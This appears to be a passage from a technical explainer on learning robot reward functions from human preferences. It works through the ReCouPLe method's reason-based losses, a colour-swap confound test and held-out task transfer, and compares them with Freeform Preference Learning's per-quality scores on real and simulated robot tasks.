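In an invented two-dimensional space, suppose the reason "the cube is larger" is ψ = (2, 0) and the task is θ = (0.8, 0.6). Early in training, the encoder places trajectory A, which picks up a large red cube, at (0.3, 0.9) and trajectory B, with a small blue cube, at (0.2, −0.9). For A, φ · ψ is 0.6 and ‖ψ‖² is 4, so φ∥ is 0.15 × (2, 0) = (0.3, 0) and φ⊥ is (0, 0.9).

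| | r∥ | r⊥ | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, large red cube | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| B, small blue cube | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.38 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The full reward correctly favours A, but almost entirely because of the second coordinate, which here records colour. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be only 0.27, so training would do little to change this.

ReCouPLe's reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to r∥ alone. If r∥ is 0.08 higher for A than for B, the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.52 and the loss is 0.65. The optimizer can lower this loss only by moving A and B farther apart along the reason's direction.

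Written out, r∥ equals (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖², so it depends on how similar the reason is to the task description, which the developers don't discuss. If the two vectors were at right angles, r∥ would be zero for every trajectory and the encoder would learn nothing from the reason loss. If they pointed in somewhat opposite directions, training would move preferred trajectories away from the reason. The test with coloured cubes avoids this risk because the reason and the task description both contain the words "cube" and "larger". For a reason like "it makes less noise" and the task "pick up the cup", r∥ would depend more on how T5 happens to embed two unrelated sentences.

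### Keeping colour out of the preference

The reason loss doesn't stop colour from also influencing the reward, so ReCouPLe adds a second loss. The equality variant squares the difference in r⊥:

equality loss = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

In the example this is 1.08², or 1.17. It falls to zero when everything unrelated to the reason contributes equally to both rewards.

The inequality variant is less strict. If d∥ and d⊥ are the differences in r∥ and r⊥ between the preferred trajectory and the other one, then

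inequality loss = −log sigmoid(d∥ − d⊥) − log sigmoid(d∥ + d⊥)

The first term rewards the encoder for making the reason explain more of the preference than everything else. By itself, it would also reward an r⊥ that favoured the wrong trajectory. The second term, an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the full reward, prevents that. For any given d∥, the sum is lowest when d⊥ is zero, so this variant also favours equality, but only weakly once the reason explains the preference well. With d∥ at 3, raising d⊥ from 0 to 1 increases the inequality loss by 0.05 and the equality loss by 1.

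The third loss is a penalty on the ratio between the two parts:

ratio penalty = max(|r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α, 0)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and α is the largest share of the reward that the reason may account for. Without this penalty, the encoder could use only the reason's direction and discard information about the rest of the task. Suppose α is 0.4 and training moves A to (0.9, 1.8) and B to (−0.9, 1.8). Then r∥ is 0.72 for A and −0.72 for B, r⊥ is 1.08 for both, and both the equality loss and the ratio penalty are zero. The second coordinate no longer distinguishes red from blue, but it can still record something the trajectories share, such as the arm lifting a cube instead of pushing it.

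### The colour-swap test

The developers tested ReCouPLe in the simulator ManiSkill, on four tasks in which an arm picks up, places, pushes or pulls the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red for Pick and Pull and always blue for Place and Push. The developers then swapped the colours for the test.

A program labelled the trajectory with the larger cube as preferred and always gave the reason "the cube is larger". One version of the test used 1,000 pairs per task and gave the network each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. The other used 500 pairs per task and gave the network camera images.

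One baseline learns from the comparisons alone. Another, based on *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, adds a Bradley–Terry loss on φ · ψ but doesn't split the trajectory. For methods trained on two tasks at once, the table shows how often each gave the higher reward to the correct trajectory after the swap.

| | Pick, from numbers | Place, from numbers | Pick, from images | Push, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
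| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Added reason score | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 84%. The 17% on Pick from images is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that network had mostly learned to prefer red.

The equality variant does best here, probably because the preferred and rejected trajectories differ little except in the cube. When the developers removed the equality loss, average accuracy after the swap fell from 87% to 73%. Removing the ratio penalty as well made no further difference in the two-task setting. They didn't remove the ratio penalty alone, so its contribution is unclear.

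ReCouPLe's advantage depends on the setting. With all four tasks and numbers as input, the equality variant got 86% on Pull, while both baselines got 91%. Its average over the four tasks was 88%, against 86% for comparisons only. The advantage remained large with images as input, at 96% against 53% on Pick and 98% against 59% on Pull. A network that receives size as a number can find it without much help, but colour is much easier to detect than size in an image.

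A second image test used the colour of the floor as the misleading cue. Here the reasons varied, with four for one task and five for the other, and the inequality variant did better. After the swap, it scored 79% on Push and 90% on Push-Wall, compared with 71% and 76% for the equality variant and 37% and 23% for learning from comparisons alone.

### What the reasons add

Splitting the trajectory isn't enough for the network to learn that "larger" refers to size. T5 learned its vector for the sentence from text, but the trajectory encoder has to learn what to represent along that vector's direction from the same confounded pairs. If Pick were the only task, the encoder could represent redness there instead of size and still satisfy all three losses.

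The second task makes it harder for the encoder to rely on colour instead of size, because the larger cube is red in Pick and blue in Place, while the reason has the same vector in both. The encoder could still learn a separate colour rule for each kind of motion, but size is the simpler explanation. No results are reported for ReCouPLe trained on one task, so the experiments don't show that a reason would help in the paper's own toy box example.

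A more direct remedy is to include some large blue boxes in the training pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which analyses reward learning in causal terms, likewise recommends targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data.

Every pair in the cube test has the same reason, so the reasons add only one sentence to the whole dataset. That may be why so few are enough. The equality variant still got 78% on Pick after the swap when only 25% of the pairs had a reason. It got 77% when 50% had one, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance. Adding the reason helped more than adding comparisons, since 200 pairs per task with reasons gave 73%, while 2,000 pairs without them gave 69%.

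The developers also replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The equality variant's accuracy on Pick rose from 82% to 87%. This shows that varied wording does no harm in training, but it doesn't test unseen wording. ReCouPLe uses reasons only in training, and the finished reward depends only on the trajectory and the task description.

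All the data in these experiments came from simulation, and a program generated the reasons using fixed rules. A real person who has seen only large red boxes might say "because it picked the red one", even if size was what mattered. ReCouPLe would then treat colour as the cause. The developers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and suggest asking for them only when they would be most useful.

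### A task with no comparisons of its own

Because different tasks can share reasons, ReCouPLe may also help with a task for which nobody has given preferences. A test of this in Meta-World used three training tasks: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall. The held-out task was lifting the puck to a goal without a wall.

The data resembled ordinary use more than the cube test did. Trajectories varied in quality, and each of the 2,000 pairs per task had its own reason, such as "lifts puck cleanly" or "guides puck past wall". The program picked each reason from the parts of the true reward, much as the synthetic human of Yang and colleagues picks a feature to comment on.

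On the held-out task, the equality variant got 66% of comparisons right, the inequality variant 63%, and both baselines 55%. The test used 100 pairs, so the better variant got about 11 more right than the baselines. An accuracy of 66% is low, but ReCouPLe did no better on the training task most similar to this one, lifting past a wall. Policies trained with its rewards also succeeded more often on the held-out task than those trained with the baselines' rewards.

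The developers explain the transfer as arithmetic. Lifting with a wall, minus pushing with a wall, plus pushing without a wall, should give lifting without a wall, much as "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives "Queen". Because the new task combines familiar parts, the test provides little evidence about tasks that need a skill or feature missing from training.

An earlier workshop paper by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, held out pushing without a wall instead. The inequality variant got 79%, compared with 33% for comparisons only, but this gap exaggerates the benefit. The comparisons-only network also got 33% on pushing past a wall, one of its training tasks, although a network trained on that task alone got 79%. Combining the tasks had evidently hurt this baseline even on a task it was trained on. The other baseline's 70% is a fairer comparison.

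### Why freezing T5 may help

Yang and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning T5, but ReCouPLe keeps it frozen. Hwang and colleagues say that freezing it keeps meanings the same across tasks.

A plausible reason for this is that a frozen encoder keeps the relationships between sentences that T5 learned from a large amount of text, so a new description at least has a sensible position relative to familiar ones. If training adjusted T5 to three tasks, the vectors for their descriptions and reasons would move to fit the data. The vector for a fourth task's description would move too, but nothing in the data would ensure that it ended up in a useful place.

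A similar problem occurs in pretrained robot policies. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took a policy pretrained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on one more. The policy improved at the new task but increasingly lost its ability to do the earlier ones, and it overfitted to the new training scenes. This is only an analogy, because ReCouPLe's developers don't compare a frozen T5 with a fine-tuned one.

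Yang and colleagues' system also needs an encoder that gives "faster" and "slower" opposite directions, which a frozen T5 does poorly. ReCouPLe's tests contain no such opposites. If T5 gave "it moves faster" and "it moves slower" nearly the same vector, the reason loss would push trajectories the same way for both, and the model would have trouble learning from a user who wanted speed in one task and slowness in another. Freezing the encoder may therefore work well for carrying reasons over to new tasks but poorly for opposite requests.

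### One score for each named quality

In Freeform Preference Learning, people watch videos of two trajectories side by side and compare them on several named qualities, rather than choosing which is better overall. One test task is moving toast from a tray to a plate. If the robot grabs the toast with its gripper in one video, and uses a spatula but drops the toast in the other, it is easy to say that the second is more hygienic and the first plates the toast better, even though it is hard to say which is better overall.

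For a quality q, let A be the trajectory that the person prefers in that respect and B the other one. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A, q) − r(B, q))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a separate reward for each quality. If the person marks the trajectories as equal on a quality, the developers discard that label.

On the real robot, r is a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a pretrained model that processes images and text. Its input is a question such as "What is the score for speed?" followed by camera images from the trajectory. It outputs a score for each sampled moment, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's score for that quality.

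The developers then convert each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average. If the speed scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a trajectory that scores 16 gets the label "speed: 1.2". They train a policy to imitate all the recorded trajectories, good and bad, with each trajectory's labels in the prompt, so the policy learns what kinds of motion go with which scores. At test time, someone can ask for fast, smooth motion by putting high speed and smoothness scores in the prompt.

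### Six tasks and a 38-point gain

The developers tested FPL on four tasks with a real arm and two in simulation. The real tasks were setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and placing a cube in one of three bowls. Each method had 20 attempts per real task.

| Success rate | FPL | Overall preferences | Imitation with added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
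| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube in a bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The overall-preference method used the same kind of policy as FPL but learned only one score. It received about as many labels as FPL did on three of the four tasks. The last column is for a policy that imitates the demonstrations and successful later attempts.

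FPL's reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between its average and that of the second-best method on the four real tasks. The cube task inflates this gain slightly. It requires putthe cube in a requested bowl, but the other methods had no score with which to request one. They succeeded between 19% and 43% of the time, roughly what choosing among three bowls at random would give. Without this task, the gain is 33 points, which is still large.

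In simulation, the robot had to put a piece of bread and a can into boxes in the right order without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and the overall-preference method in 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. A third method, which averaged FPL's separate scores and trained a policy to imitate higher-scoring trajectories more strongly, succeeded in only 18%. This is weak evidence against merging scores, because the overall-preference method also has just one score. On this task, how the policy used its score mattered more than how many scores it had.

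People could name qualities themselves, and in the toast task they wrote 41 different labels, which the developers grouped into six topics, including speed, cleanliness and plating quality. In the shorts-folding task, people first commented on whether each fold happened. Once the robot could fold reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment. A fixed list of qualities written at the start might have missed this change.

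### New combinations and requests

The second simulated task tests whether FPL can combine qualities in a way its training data doesn't. The robot has to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The data includes fast and slow trajectories to the left peg, but only slow ones to the right peg.

When the developers asked for both high speed and the right peg, FPL succeeded every time and was faster than any right-peg trajectory in its data. It took about 35% less time than the overall-preference method. The policy had apparently learned what counts as fast from left-peg trajectories and applied it to the right peg. Adding the direction for "faster" to a slow trajectory relies on the same kind of transfer.

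They also tested steering, which means changing the requested scores without retraining. When asked for the left peg instead, the policy again succeeded every time. The overall-preference method also reached the left peg in 96% or 97% of attempts, depending on how many labels it had, but took over 50% longer. Two possible goals may not require separate scores, since a high overall score can represent one peg and a low score the other. The three bowls are a better test because a single score is poorly suited to choosing among three targets.

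None of these experiments tested a quality left out of training. The robot combined speed and peg position in a new way, but people had already compared trajectories on both. The simulated experiments didn't use language, because the reward network had a separate output for each quality instead of taking a text question as input.

On the real robot, the reward model could in principle answer a question about a quality it hadn't seen, such as "gentleness", and its pretraining might help it recognize some signs of gentleness in the images. But nobody tested whether the score would be right, and the policy accepts only the qualities it was trained with. The developers list this as a limitation.

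### Does a quality need a direction?

The FPL paper criticizes shared-space methods for needing a dedicated space in which language and trajectories align, and for merging everything the person cares about into one score.

The methods are similar on the first point. The alignment loss of Yang and colleagues is FPL's loss with ψ · φ as the score, and both methods need example pairs for each property. The difference is that a shared space requires the score to be a dot product, while FPL uses a large network to process the images and the question together.

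The dot product is restrictive because the trajectory encoder has to compress the whole motion into one vector without access to the question. FPL's network can use different details for different questions, such as the gripper's fingers for hygiene and the toast's position for plating. This should help with qualities that are hard to measure, but the FPL paper doesn't compare it with any shared-space method, so there is no direct evidence of how much it helps.

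A system can add a direction to a trajectory's vector, which lets Yang and colleagues learn from one trajectory per query. FPL's score for "speed" measures how fast a trajectory is, but it doesn't supply an improved trajectory to compare with the one the person just watched. FPL therefore needs a pair of trajectories for every judgment about speed.

FPL partly makes up for this by asking several questions about each pair. In the toast task, people gave about five labels per pair, or 2.5 for each trajectory watched. Those labels carry at most about 2.5 bits per trajectory, compared with up to 3.3 bits for a choice among ten commands. Real answers carry less in both cases, and the comparison ignores typing time, but it suggests that neither format provides far more information than the other.

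The second objection is valid for the finished reward functions. ReCouPLe's and Yang and colleagues' each produce a single number, so a user can't later ask for the same behaviour with more speed by changing one setting. But a shared space doesn't have to have this limit, because the dot product of a trajectory with the vector for "faster" already gives a separate speed score, which a policy could use in the same way as FPL's.

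A robot must also decide how much speed to give up for more care. Yang and colleagues infer this trade-off from the commands a person chooses. In FPL, whoever sets the target scores decides it, and its developers leave the automatic choice of suitable values to future work. Asking for the highest score on every quality may not work, because the data may contain no motion that is both very fast and very careful.

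FPL could still be a natural way to carry out comparative commands, though its developers didn't try this. If a robot heard "go faster" after a trajectory with a speed score of 0.2, it could raise the target to 1.2 and keep the other scores the same. The change would be one standard deviation of the speed scores in the data, a clear size that the length of a command vector doesn't provide.

Extending it to many tasks would require far more comparisons on named qualities, which existing large datasets mostly lack. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, partly by comparing pairs. But the comparisons are about which trajectory better completes the task, so the model can distinguish successful attempts from failed ones without learning what makes one success gentler than another.
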